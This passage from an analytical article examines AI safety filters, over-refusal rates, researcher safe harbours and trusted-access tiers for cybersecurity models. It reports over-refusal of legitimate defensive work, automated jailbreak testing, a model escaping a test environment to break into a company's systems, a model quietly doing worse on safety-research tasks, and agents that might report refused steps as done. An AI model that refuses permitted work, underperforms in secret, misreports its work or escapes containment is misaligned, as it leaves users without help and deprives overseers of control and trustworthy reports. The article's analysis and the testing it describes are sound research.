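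If the August version is accurate, it suggests that most of the biology fallbacks at launch in June were unnecessary by Anthropic's own later judgment, at least in the mix of requests it tested. Suppose the old filter flagged 100 biology requests and the new one flags 15 of them. Unless the new filter is missing dangerous requests, Anthropic now thinks Fable 5 should answer the other 85.

Anthropic also applies the 60% figure to two different measures. It says its new cybersecurity safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives", and elsewhere that Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. The two figures needn't match, because interventions include correct ones as well as false positives. The company says the improvement is partly because Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities.

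To see why that matters, suppose the old filter intervened 100 times, and 40 of those interventions stopped people looking for vulnerabilities in their own code. Allowing that work removes 40 interventions without improving the filter's ability to tell harmless requests from harmful ones. If a more accurate filter then removes another 20, the total has fallen by 60%, but two-thirds of that drop came from changing the rules. Programmers would be equally pleased with either kind of change, but someone judging the technology would want the two reported separately.

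It is also unclear whether Anthropic's comparison with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5" refers to the launch version or the stricter one that followed the Amazon bypass. If it means the stricter one, some of the 60% reduction only reversed the extra mistakes that version introduced. The rest was a further improvement, because Anthropic also says it expects significantly fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch.

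A better test would take requests that somebody else has judged harmless and count how many the filter blocks. Anthropic did something close to this by sampling cybersecurity sessions from two older Claude models and having a language model pick out the purely defensive ones, such as fixing known flaws or responding to a break-in. Fable 5.1's filter blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's, but more than the filters on Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Programmers who are often blocked may do better with a less capable model.

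Anthropic released a newer version, Fable 5.2, in November. It describes the model as having strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and directs organisations doing beneficial work in those fields to apply for Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The 85% and 60% reductions apply to the August and September filters, so they can't be used as error rates for Fable 5.2.

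### Did loosening the filters let more harm through?

A fall in mistaken blocks is an improvement only if the filter still catches harmful requests, because a provider could eliminate false positives by switching the filter off. The evidence on whether filters still block harmful requests is much better for cybersecurity than for biology.

When Anthropic rewrote the biology filter in August, it checked that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful requests and dual-use research. The announcement did not include a miss rate. Filters that catch 99% and 99.9% of dangerous requests would both generally trigger, but the first would miss ten times as many. Given how much harm Anthropic thinks a biological weapon could do, that difference might matter more than all the fallbacks the rewrite removed.

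Anthropic reports several tests of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter. The filter caught essentially everything in a set of harmful examples, so that test can't reveal small differences between the filter and its predecessor. A harder test used an automated attacker that could make up to 400 calls to the model and go back to an earlier point whenever the filter blocked it. The attacker's tasks included encrypting a victim's files for ransom and secretly copying out data. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5.

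Outside testers also found little. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful information on two of the dual-use ones. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking the model and found no universal jailbreak. So loosening the filter in September doesn't seem to have made it noticeably easier to defeat.

However, these tests used the new rules. Gray Swan's attacker also got Fable 5.1 to find vulnerabilities in files of code and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, but neither counted as a failure because Anthropic now allows both. In June, finding vulnerabilities was most of what Amazon's researchers had achieved by getting past Fable 5's safeguards. More restricted requests were getting through by September if counted under the June rules, but not under the September rules.

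Anthropic has a reasonable case for the change. It now allows searches of source code, the human-readable form of a program, which the software's maintainers usually have. It still blocks searches of finished programs without the source code because it judges that attackers do this more often. If that is right, the newly allowed requests help defenders more than attackers, and blocking them in June prevented little harm.

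In real use, the attacks a filter misses are much harder to count than the harmless requests it flags. Providers can find false alarms by reviewing flagged requests, and the affected users often complain. A successful attacker won't complain, and the requests a filter missed are hidden among all the other unflagged ones. If one request in 100,000 were malicious, even a careful review of 10,000 random unflagged requests would probably find none. Providers therefore rely on staged attacks, which show what a filter can withstand but not how often people get past it.

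### How 5% can mean nearly everyone

An average across all users can hide a near-total block on a small group. Suppose biologists account for 4,000 of 100,000 sessions, and a filter triggers in 98% of their sessions and 1% of everyone else's. It would trigger in 3,920 of the biologists' sessions and 960 others, or 4,880 in total. The provider could truthfully report that its safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions, even though the product would be nearly unusable for biologists.

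Independent testers found a similar pattern in Fable 5 in June. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects their results. Artificial Analysis, which runs a combined index of ten tests, found that the model fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. Vals AI, another testing company, reported that the model refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity. The evaluators for Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents, reported a refusal rate of about 35%.

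Vals AI also scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the questions it refused and once with every refusal counted as a failure. The overall index barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, counting refusals as failures lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. The gap of about 38 points comes entirely from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so the filter must have blocked at least that share of the test.

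These results don't measure how often ordinary users met the filter, because testers deliberately choose difficult technical questions, such as graduate-level chemistry problems, that few people work on every day. They do show why a single average describes the product poorly. The filter affected a biologist who bought Fable 5 in June much more than a novelist who bought it at the same time.

Opus 4.8's good answers also count in Anthropic's favour, because with fallback switched on, the biologist could get correct answers to most of these exam questions from the weaker model. Developers who hadn't switched it on would have seen a result closer to the 55.56%.

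Safeguards can also interfere with work that has nothing to do with weapons. On a test of business workflows, Fable 5 scored 17.1% and the less capable Opus 5 scored 26.9%. Anthropic says Fable 5 got zero on the tasks where its safeguards intervened, which probably lowered its score. A customer choosing a model for office work would have had good reason to pick Opus 5, though Anthropic doesn't say how much of the gap the safeguards account for.

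A more useful report from a provider would give separate rates for different groups, such as people asking about their health, students, programmers and professional biologists. It would also include the number of users who had more than, say, a tenth of their requests flagged. Providers that keep records for safety monitoring should be able to at least estimate these figures without publishing anyone's prompts.

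### Did Google tighten Gemini's filters?

The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) collects complaints from users who believe Google made Gemini much stricter in late August 2026. They say the app began to refuse fiction that mentioned blood or injury, and sometimes suggested a crisis helpline instead. One person asked how to convert a document to Markdown, a simple text format, and Gemini treated the question as a possible security risk and prompt injection. Others lost whole conversations when a single message set off the filter.

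The blog links these problems to a version of the app released around 26 August. It cites data from the app tracker MWM showing that Gemini's rating on Google's Play Store fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars in the reviews that followed. Google's release notes, as quoted in the blog, mentioned only "the latest advances from our models".

A sudden wave of similar complaints is some evidence that something changed, but weak evidence of what changed. Google may have lowered a filter's threshold or released a new model that refuses more often by itself. The phrase in the release notes fits both explanations, and users would see much the same thing either way. Ratings can fall for any reason people dislike an update. Once a complaint spreads, users also start to notice and report refusals they would previously have ignored.

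The source, The AI Downside, is an anonymous blog devoted to AI's faults. One of the article's main pieces of evidence is an open letter from a user who ran 26 tests and concluded that Gemini blocks harmless character descriptions while letting explicit drawings through. The article dates this letter both to 9 August, before the update the letter is supposed to be about, and to 9 September, a day after the article's own date.

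The Markdown refusal is still plausible. Documents often contain instructions, and a prompt-injection filter has to determine whether they are meant for the model. A user converting an instruction manual could easily trigger it. Forum posts can't show whether this happened to one person or to thousands.

According to the blog, Google's AI Studio, a tool for developers, has sliders for some safety settings, while the consumer app has none. Some developers complain that AI Studio now erases answers partway through even when they choose "Block none". Letting users choose their own settings makes sense for violent fiction, where the person most likely to be upset is the one asking. It wouldn't work for biological weapons, because an attacker would choose the loosest setting.

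To settle the argument, someone would have to send the same harmless prompts to the app many times, both before and after the update, and count the refusals.

### How researchers test for over-refusal

An over-refusal benchmark is a fixed set of requests that sound sensitive but deserve an answer, such as how to kill a frozen computer process or which medicines are dangerous to combine. Researchers send these to a model and count how many it declines. A good benchmark includes many prompts that share words with dangerous ones, since a model is unlikely to refuse a plainly harmless request, such as one for a pancake recipe.

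The score means little by itself, because a model that answers everything would get a perfect 0%. Testers therefore run a matching set of harmful prompts and report both results. Anthropic does this with prompts in seven languages covering 16 areas of its usage policy. It tests each model once with no system prompt, as a developer might use it, and once with the Claude.ai system prompt. The results below are from the September 2026 system card.

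| Model | Harmless prompts refused, no system prompt | Harmless prompts refused, Claude.ai | Harmful prompts handled safely, no system prompt | Harmful prompts handled safely, Claude.ai |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |

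All four models refused very few harmless prompts in Anthropic's tests, which left out the classifiers that Anthropic adds for the public. Fable 5 answered biology questions in those tests, but the separate classifiers blocked nearly all of Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions. Fable 5's 0.01% refusal rate therefore understated how often a biologist would have been blocked in June by a factor of several thousand.

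The benchmark is still a fair test of the model's own training, which affects every conversation. It also shows how much a few paragraphs of instructions can change the model's answers. With the Claude.ai system prompt, Fable 5.1's rate of unsafe answers to harmful prompts fell from 5.33% to 0.47%, while its refusals of harmless prompts rose from zero to 0.34%. That seems an excellent trade if both sets of prompts count equally.

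In real traffic, harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose people send a million requests on sensitive subjects, and 1,000 are harmful. At these rates, the system prompt would prevent about 49 unsafe answers and cause about 3,400 mistaken refusals, or roughly 70 for each unsafe answer. Whether that is worthwhile again depends on *H* and *B*. It probably is for requests about violent extremism, but may not be for requests about safer drug use.

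On the harmful prompts, Fable 5.1 fell furthest behind Opus 5 on drug advice. In one case it declined to give a dose for an injection but described how to inject more safely. Many of the answers Anthropic marked as unsafe actively discouraged drug use, and the company says it grades strictly on purpose to find more kinds of failure. A public health worker might consider some of those answers exactly right. If so, a model could improve its safety score by becoming less helpful to people at risk, and the over-refusal score would not show this, because these prompts are in the harmful set.

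The results depend heavily on who decides which prompts are appropriate to answer. Anthropic wrote the policy, classified the requests and tested its own models. That approach is sensible for checking whether a model follows the company's rules, but it can't show whether the rules are too strict. An outside benchmark could run requests that biologists or nurses consider routine through the public product with every filter switched on. The testers who evaluated Fable 5 in June did this almost by accident while trying to measure the model's capabilities.

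## How do the restrictions affect researchers and other professionals?

A filter that most people never notice can interrupt a security analyst, a virologist or an AI researcher several times a day, because their normal work uses the same vocabulary as misuse, and often the same material. An analyst removing a virus from a company's computers needs to know how it hides and spreads, and so does someone trying to improve the virus. Filters affect people who test safeguards even more, because they can find out whether a filter works only by trying to defeat it, which looks like an attack to the provider until the tester explains it.

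Some of these blocks are deliberate. After Fable 5 returned from its suspension, Anthropic published a list of what the model's cybersecurity filter should block. The list includes penetration testing, bug-bounty work (finding flaws in a company's software for a reward) and security assessments of industrial control systems, telephone networks and payment systems. It also covers help with evading antivirus software and copying stolen data out of a network. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use both techniques, but judges that they help attackers far more.

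The list allows incident response (investigating and stopping a break-in) and taking malware apart to see what it does, but it prohibits modifying or debugging malware. Analysts sometimes have to do that, for example to switch off a check that stops the malware from running in a laboratory, so a single investigation can move from allowed to prohibited work.

### Refusals in a student cyber-defence competition

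Other refusals are mistakes. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured these using prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest in which student teams protect live computer systems from attacks by professionals. The researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers. They analysed 2,390 single-message conversations with three 2024 models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3. They counted every refusal as a mistake because every prompt came from a defender in an authorised contest.

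The study identified refusals using software that searched each answer for stock phrases, such as "I'm unable to" or "against my guidelines". The count covers flat refusals, refusals with an explanation and vague answers that avoid useful detail. Campbell's (2026) summary for a wider audience, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, describes the overall 12.2% as "outright" refusals, but the study's definition is broader.

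| Group of prompts | Counted as refusals |
|---|---:|
| All 2,390 | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 6.6% |
| System hardening (making a computer harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Hardening a system is among the most defensive kinds of security work, so a refusal rate of 43.8% is striking, but the figure is less certain than it looks. It could mean seven refusals out of 16 or 70 out of 160, and the text of the paper doesn't give the counts. The software also counted any answer containing "could be used for" or "potentially malicious" as a refusal, though a helpful answer might advise a student to turn off a service because it "could be used for" an attack. This flaw probably doesn't explain the whole difference between tasks, because answers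 about logs would presumably mention malicious activity too, and none of those counted as refusals.

Three of the researchers checked the software by reading 200 answers. Their published agreement figures imply that the software flagged 100 answers as refusals, of which the readers agreed with 65, and missed five refusals among the other 100. If those rates hold for the whole dataset, about 100 of the 291 counted refusals were wrong, but the software also missed about 100 real ones, so the overall rate would still be around 12%. The rates for individual tasks are less certain because the two kinds of error may not balance within each task.

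Models refused 30.5% of the prompts containing a word such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues call the two groups semantically equivalent, but they contained different requests written by students, and those that mention exploits may be closer to attacks. The researchers could predict refusals much better from a numerical representation of each prompt's overall meaning than from the listed words and claims of authorisation, so the models were not simply reacting to single words. Refused prompts also tended to resemble one another. It seems the models had learned to avoid a broad area of meaning that includes a good deal of defensive work.

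### Did it help to say that the work was authorised?

The models refused more often when prompts stated that the work was authorised. They refused 21.8% of prompts that included a phrase such as "blue team" (the defenders in a security exercise) or named the competition, and 11.6% of prompts that didn't. Campbell and colleagues suggest that mentioning permission may signal that a request is sensitive, or that the models may have learned that attackers often pretend to have permission.

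It is less clear that stating authorisation made refusals more likely. Students had more reason to explain requests they knew sounded bad, so the riskiest requests may have come with the most explanations. The most striking figure is a 50% refusal rate for prompts with both an attack-related word and a claim of authorisation. Based on the published percentages, only about ten prompts had both, so this figure probably represents five refusals.

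The researchers also rewrote refused prompts to remove the claims of authorisation, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence because the task stayed roughly the same. However, chatbots often answer the same prompt differently on a second attempt, and the paper doesn't report rerunning the original prompts, so some refused prompts might have succeeded without rewriting. The paper's one full example is a student's request for a program that would scan every web application on a network and try default passwords every five seconds. Llama refused, then helped after the rewrite. Many people would consider the refusal the better decision, since Llama couldn't verify whose network it was.

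Anyone can type a claim of authorisation into a prompt, which is a good reason for a model to discount it. Campbell therefore wants the surrounding system to signal authorisation to the model, which is roughly what trusted-access programmes attempt.

The sample can't show how often current products refuse defenders, because all three models are now old and much of the blocking has moved to separate classifiers. It contains no prompts from attackers, so it also can't show whether the models refused attackers more often. The researchers planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its contest score, but the paper reports no result, so it's unclear how much the refusals hurt the teams. Students could also reword a refused request, but the researchers looked only at single messages. Campbell and colleagues worry more about AI agents that defend a network on their own, because an agent might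 skip a refused step and report that the job was done.

### Security teams in the middle of an attack

Losing ten minutes to a refusal matters more when an intruder is already inside the network. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) argues that security teams have come to depend on a few providers whose filters suit the general public but obstruct professionals. He works for Talos, Cisco's threat research arm. Cisco sells security products and Talos sells incident response services, so both benefit if companies doubt that a general-purpose chatbot is enough. Other security researchers seem to share his frustration, though. *It blocked us at 'hello '* mentions that refusals had annoyed them after earlier Anthropic releases too.

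Bianco's main example is from July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had removed the model's safeguards for the test. According to Bianco, Hugging Face's usual commercial model refused to help investigate. Staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and the switch delayed the response.

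This example illustrates the problem well, though Bianco doesn't say how long the delay lasted or what damage it did. It also shows that defenders can use open-weight models. Bianco responds that Hugging Face hosts such models as its business, while most companies couldn't set one up in the middle of a crisis. That seems right, so the problem is partly a lack of preparation. He recommends that security teams track how often their models refuse and have a fallback ready, which is sensible whether or not the filters are justified.

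He also claims that safety measures don't hinder attackers, because they can choose a model that doesn't refuse or strip the safety training out of one that does. This is true of attackers who are content with an open-weight model, but those who want the strongest commercial model have to get past the same filters as everyone else. How much that matters depends on how far open models lag behind. Bianco says they have closed most of the gap in reasoning, while the research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that they were still six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. In a field moving this fast, a six-month lag is a real disadvantage for attackers who use open models, and equally for defenders who have had to switch to them.

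Anthropic's published rules would allow most of what Bianco wants help with, including malware analysis and incident response. His complaint is therefore strongest where a filter blocks work that those rules allow, and where Anthropic restricts work on purpose.

### Did Claude block US public health researchers during an outbreak?

In July 2026, The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reported that Claude's restrictions had blocked researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, during a hantavirus outbreak. If true, this would be one of the most serious false positives on record, because hantaviruses can kill and an agency handling an outbreak needs answers quickly.

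The evidence for this claim is weak, consisting of one sentence in an article based on Wall Street Journal reporting. The article doesn't name the model or say how many researchers were affected, what they asked or whether they got their answers another way, and it includes no comment from the CDC or Anthropic. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises the same reporting without mentioning the CDC.

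An outbreak on a cruise ship was making headlines in early May, as Stobbe (2026) reported for the Associated Press, but Fable 5 did not come out until 9 June. If The Next Web meant that outbreak, Fable 5 was not responsible, and an earlier Claude model with narrower biology filters probably was. *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, a forum discussion from May, offers some support for this. One user said that Claude answered questions about the virus itself but flagged the chat as soon as they asked about developing a vaccine. CDC researchers might well ask similar questions, so the CDC story is plausible, but it remains unconfirmed.

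Better-documented complaints come from individual scientists. In *Same vaccine question, three AI models, different answers*, a researcher describes looking for help with a vaccine against Lassa fever, a viral disease that had resurged in Nigeria, where the government had asked scientists to develop one. The researcher accepts that biological safeguards are important but asks whether a model could recognise good intentions. The differing answers were useful to this scientist because a refusal from one company still left the others to try. But not everyone can pay for three services, and a careless or malicious user can also try another model after a refusal.

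Anthropic argues for caution because some people who present themselves as ordinary scientists hide what they are doing. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* describes accounts that the company banned after scientists got around its regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. One scientist had asked in May for help with a grant application for experiments on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists and their institutions, partly because it wasn't sure what they intended. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it stopped a weapons programme or banned virologists who were secretive for another reason, such as working in a country where Claude isn't available.

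OpenAI has faced the opposite criticism, that its models refuse too little. Its executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals would block health researchers. The Decoder reports that hundreds of users asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons, and that some got step-by-step guides that employees said a high-school biology student could follow. Concern for legitimate researchers is a much better reason to build a more precise filter than to relax an imprecise one on the most dangerous subjects.

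### Researchers who study AI itself

AI safety researchers can set off several filters in one project. To test whether a model will help with a cyberattack, they have to ask it to. To study how deception develops, they may train a small model to deceive, using much the same code as a company building a commercial product. Fable 5 had filters for cybersecurity, biology and frontier AI development, which could flag both kinds of work.

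Anthropic built the last of these filters to catch large-scale development work, which few safety researchers do. The company expected more false positives once it replaced its hidden limits with visible ones, though researchers would at least know when the filter flagged their ordinary training code. Anthropic estimated how much traffic the original limits would affect but didn't separate safety researchers from the competitors it was worried about, so nobody outside the company can say how many researchers those limits caught by mistake.

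A fallback to Opus can defeat the purpose of research on the strongest models. Someone measuring how well Fable 5 finds software flaws learns nothing about Fable 5 from an answer by Opus, and has to discard that result even if the fallback is clearly labelled. The missing results will be concentrated in the most dangerous subjects, which safety researchers most want to measure.

### Does training against manipulation make models resist researchers?

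A more radical complaint is that safety training affects the model's character as well as its answers. simeon_c (2026) makes this argument in *Further Meditations on the "Sorry Dave-idad, I'm afraid I can't do that" Incident*, a LessWrong forum post written in response to an incident in which an AI model in effect refused a request from the writer's co-founder.

The post argues that providers now expect a model to hold out against skilled people who spend weeks looking for ways to persuade it, which no human could manage. According to the post, a model can resist this well only by becoming extremely suspicious of anything near the forbidden subject. It then treats a researcher with a legitimate cybersecurity task as an enemy and may work against them. The writer predicts that this behaviour will increase steeply as tasks get closer to hacking, and proposes removing most cybersecurity safeguards,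 including filters. For biology, the writer would keep the separate classifiers but drop the training that changes the model's values.

The competition study supports the mildest part of this claim. Its models refused legitimate work that resembled an attack, and the one the researchers describe as safety-focused refused about three times as often as Llama. But refusing a student's request is very different from plotting against the student, and the three models differ in many ways besides their safety training.

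More direct evidence came in November 2026, when OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks presented as safety research, compared with about 16% on matched tasks presented as capabilities research. The model did not tell users its work was worse. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts and saw it grow during reinforcement learning, but did not find the exact cause. The result is consistent with the post's argument but does not show that training against misuse caused the drop.

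Other results suggest that a model can resist harmful prompts without also refusing harmless ones. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 handled nearly all harmful prompts safely, and its own training caused it to refuse almost no harmless ones. The prompts covered sensitive subjects, but most legitimate research tasks are longer and harder. OpenAI's safe-completion experiment is more direct evidence because it changed only a small model's safety training, which made the model's answers slightly safer and much more helpful.

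The post makes a weaker, tentative claim that filters alone could make a model paranoid, because a filter that triggers ends that running copy of the model. But a filter added after training doesn't change what the model has learned. Filters could affect behaviour if the model encountered them during training, or learned about them from its instructions, and tried to avoid triggering them. Comparing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could test the claim, since they are the same underlying model with different classifiers. If both are equally suspicious of a legitimate researcher, the filters are probably not responsible.

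To test the main claim, a developer would have to train two copies of one model, training only one of them to resist jailbreaks, and give both the same legitimate research tasks. The post proposes several experiments but reports no results. It also suggests that removing the safeguards built into commercial models would be an easy decision if more than half of serious cyberattacks already use those models. That test would mislead, because commercial models could account for most successful attacks even if their safeguards stopped most attempts. For example, if attackers made 1,000 attempts with commercial models, the safeguards stopped 900, and another 80 attacks succeeded with open-weight models, commercial models would account for 100 of the 180 successful attacks, or 56%.

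### Outside testers and the fear of losing an account

Providers hire some people to attack their models, but others, including academics, journalists and hobbyists, do so uninvited and usually have to break the providers' rules. OpenAI's terms of use forbid users to bypass its protective measures, and Anthropic's usage policy forbids jailbreaking its products without permission. Providers need such rules to have clear grounds for closing a criminal's account, but the rules also apply to people who bypass a safeguard in order to report the flaw.

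Researchers who lose their accounts can't repeat their experiments, which can end a project. The loss may also interrupt unrelated work on the same account. Even a cautious study can look like misuse. A researcher measuring over-refusal might send 1,000 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and if the filter flags 5% of them, the account gets 50 flags. Some testers also fear a lawsuit. In a case The New York Times had started, OpenAI accused the newspaper of having "hacked" its products. Although OpenAI was the defendant, the accusation showed that a provider may use its terms against people who prompt a model to collect evidence.

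In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed that companies make two promises to researchers. A legal safe harbour would commit a company not to sue researchers who test its systems in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing what they find. A technical safe harbour would protect those researchers' accounts from suspension. Both matter because each protects against only one of these risks.

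One objection to a safe harbour is that every attacker would claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting independent bodies, such as universities, decide who qualifies, so that companies wouldn't choose their own critics. A provider could also judge testers by their conduct, such as whether they report the jailbreak privately and delete any dangerous output. The company can leave a tester's account open while its filters keep blocking the tester's prompts.

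The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal law against hacking, but companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts. The policy also concerns security flaws, and it is doubtful whether a chatbot's encouragement of self-harm counts as one in the usual sense.

### What the channels of 2026 permit

Testers have more official routes than they did in 2024. Anthropic has a programme on HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with people who find flaws, where researchers can report possible cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5. In its announcement, Anthropic doesn't say whether it pays for reports or protects the accounts of people who send them. HackerOne also published a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January 2026. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, take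 no legal action over it, and exempt testers from conflicting terms of service. A company can use HackerOne without adopting this policy, so testers need to check each programme's rules.

Bug bounties give clearer permission, but for a narrow task. Anthropic let the people it invited attack its classifier prototype as hard as they liked, but only to find a universal jailbreak for weapons questions. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer ten biology questions, but people had to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Such an agreement keeps a dangerous jailbreak from spreading, but it also gives the company some control over what the public learns about its product.

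| Route | What it permits | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with the provider, or government testing | Deep testing, sometimes with special access | Anyone the provider or government hasn't chosen |
| Bug bounty | Attacks on a named system, for a named goal | Other products and other harms, and sometimes publication |
| Anthropic's reporting channel for Fable 5 | Reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks | Possibly the testing that comes before the report |
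| HackerOne's safe harbour | Good-faith testing of a company that has adopted it | Testing of every company that hasn't |

Reporting a jailbreak can also make a tester's own work harder. The Amazon bypass of Fable 5 had unlocked only what Anthropic called "routine defensive cybersecurity work". Its responsible disclosure still led to a stricter filter, which blocked some harmless uses of the model by other security researchers. A tester who expects this might keep a minor jailbreak private, which would leave the provider knowing less about its own safeguards.

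The bounties and Anthropic's channel mostly concern weapons and hacking, where providers fear the worst damage, but many of the failures that have hurt ordinary people were of another kind. Colin Fraser's conversation with Copilot about suicide would not have qualified for either company's weapons bounty or for Anthropic's cybersecurity channel. There are also some tests that no provider can authorise. In most countries it is a crime to create sexual images of children, even to find out whether a product like Grok will make them, so outside researchers have had to study images that other people had already posted.

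## Can checking who the user is replace blocking everyone?

A penetration tester and a criminal can send a chatbot the same request, but only the tester has a contract with the network's owner. Under trusted access, a provider loosens safeguards for users whose identity and purpose it has checked. The provider asks for evidence of who they are, such as a passport or a company registration, and of what they have permission to do, rather than guessing their intent from the wording of a request.

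Under the rule for weighing the two kinds of mistake, checking who the user is can change whether a provider should answer. If $10,000 of harm is at stake and a mistaken block costs $1, the provider should block a request when the chance of malice is above about one in 10,000. It should therefore block unverified requests for working attack code if one in 1,000 is malicious, but answer requests from verified professionals if only one in 100,000 is. A mistaken block probably costs a professional more than $1, which strengthens the case for answering. But if the possible harm is $100 million, the threshold falls to one in a million even when a mistaken block costs a professional $100, so the provider should refuse the professionals too.

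It is easier to check a user's identity than their permission to do something. A passport shows who someone is, but not whether a particular bank has agreed to let them attack its network. Providers mostly ask users to promise that they have permission, then monitor what they do.

### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) set out three levels of access under its cybersecurity programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer classifier blocks, for work such as analysing malware and checking that a patch works. A smaller group that protects critical infrastructure could try GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to refuse fewer requests rather than to be better at hacking.

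OpenAI illustrated the levels with two requests about a published flaw in widely used web software. One was for a program demonstrating the flaw, and the other was for the model to try it on a live server.

| Access | Write the demonstration | Try it on a live server |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GPT-5.5 | Blocked, or declined with an offer of safer help, such as a tool that finds affected versions | No example given |
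| GPT-5.5 with trusted access | Completed, with a vulnerable test server to run it on | Declined, with an offer to help check the user's own systems |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No example given | Wrote the attack procedure and tested it on a local copy |

The standard model's safer help would be enough for someone who only wanted to know whether their website was exposed, but a defender who has to prove that a repair works needs the demonstration. The live-server request gave an address but no evidence that the user owned it, so GPT-5.5-Cyber's response depended on OpenAI's earlier vetting of the account. The example doesn't show what would happen if a vetted user entered a competitor's address.

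In August OpenAI introduced two verified tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defensive work and Daybreak Red for more advanced testing. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports how often each version answered requests for advanced work, such as combining several flaws into one attack. The new GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, answered 95%, while the version available through Blue answered 2% and the standard model 1.5%. For this kind of work, passing an identity check made almost no difference to a penetration tester who couldn't get into Red. The figures don't measure how much Blue helps with malware analysis or incident response, because the requests were outside the work it is meant for.

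The current arrangement depends on the model as well as the tier. The table follows OpenAI's list from the end of November.

| Model | Not verified | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, except for Blue users inside a Red-approved organisation | Fewer refusals |
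| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Individuals can apply only for Blue. A freelance researcher who has passed every check therefore gets the same safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra as someone who has passed none. The looser setting is off by default, so approved users also have to switch it on.

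Individual applicants must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, verify their identity and own a physical security key, a small device that confirms who is logging in. OpenAI also requires them to turn on a stricter login system that disables passwords and ordinary email recovery. Someone who loses all their keys and recovery codes may lose the account permanently. These requirements are demanding for a hobbyist, but they help protect accounts that thieves would want because they can produce attack code.

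### The staged release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI used the same approach to release Astra, its first model with a "Critical" cybersecurity rating. In August, it delayed the release to add safeguards. On 1 September, it said a broadly available version was coming soon but only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity features, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. By late November, organisations approved for Red could use Astra with fewer refusals, and OpenAI was working on extending this to Blue.

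Treating users differently probably got Astra to ordinary users sooner, because they didn't have to wait for OpenAI to decide who should be allowed to write exploits. Otherwise, OpenAI would have had to hold the model back until it trusted everyone with the same version, or release it with safeguards so strict that defenders could barely use it. Ordinary users still faced safeguards that OpenAI expected to interrupt some unrelated work. OpenAI also acknowledged that the limits would stop some businesses and government agencies from finding weaknesses in their own systems.

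### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic began in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to the Mythos models so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. The Cyber Verification Program accepts applications more widely. Since October it has had three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes as follows.

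| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
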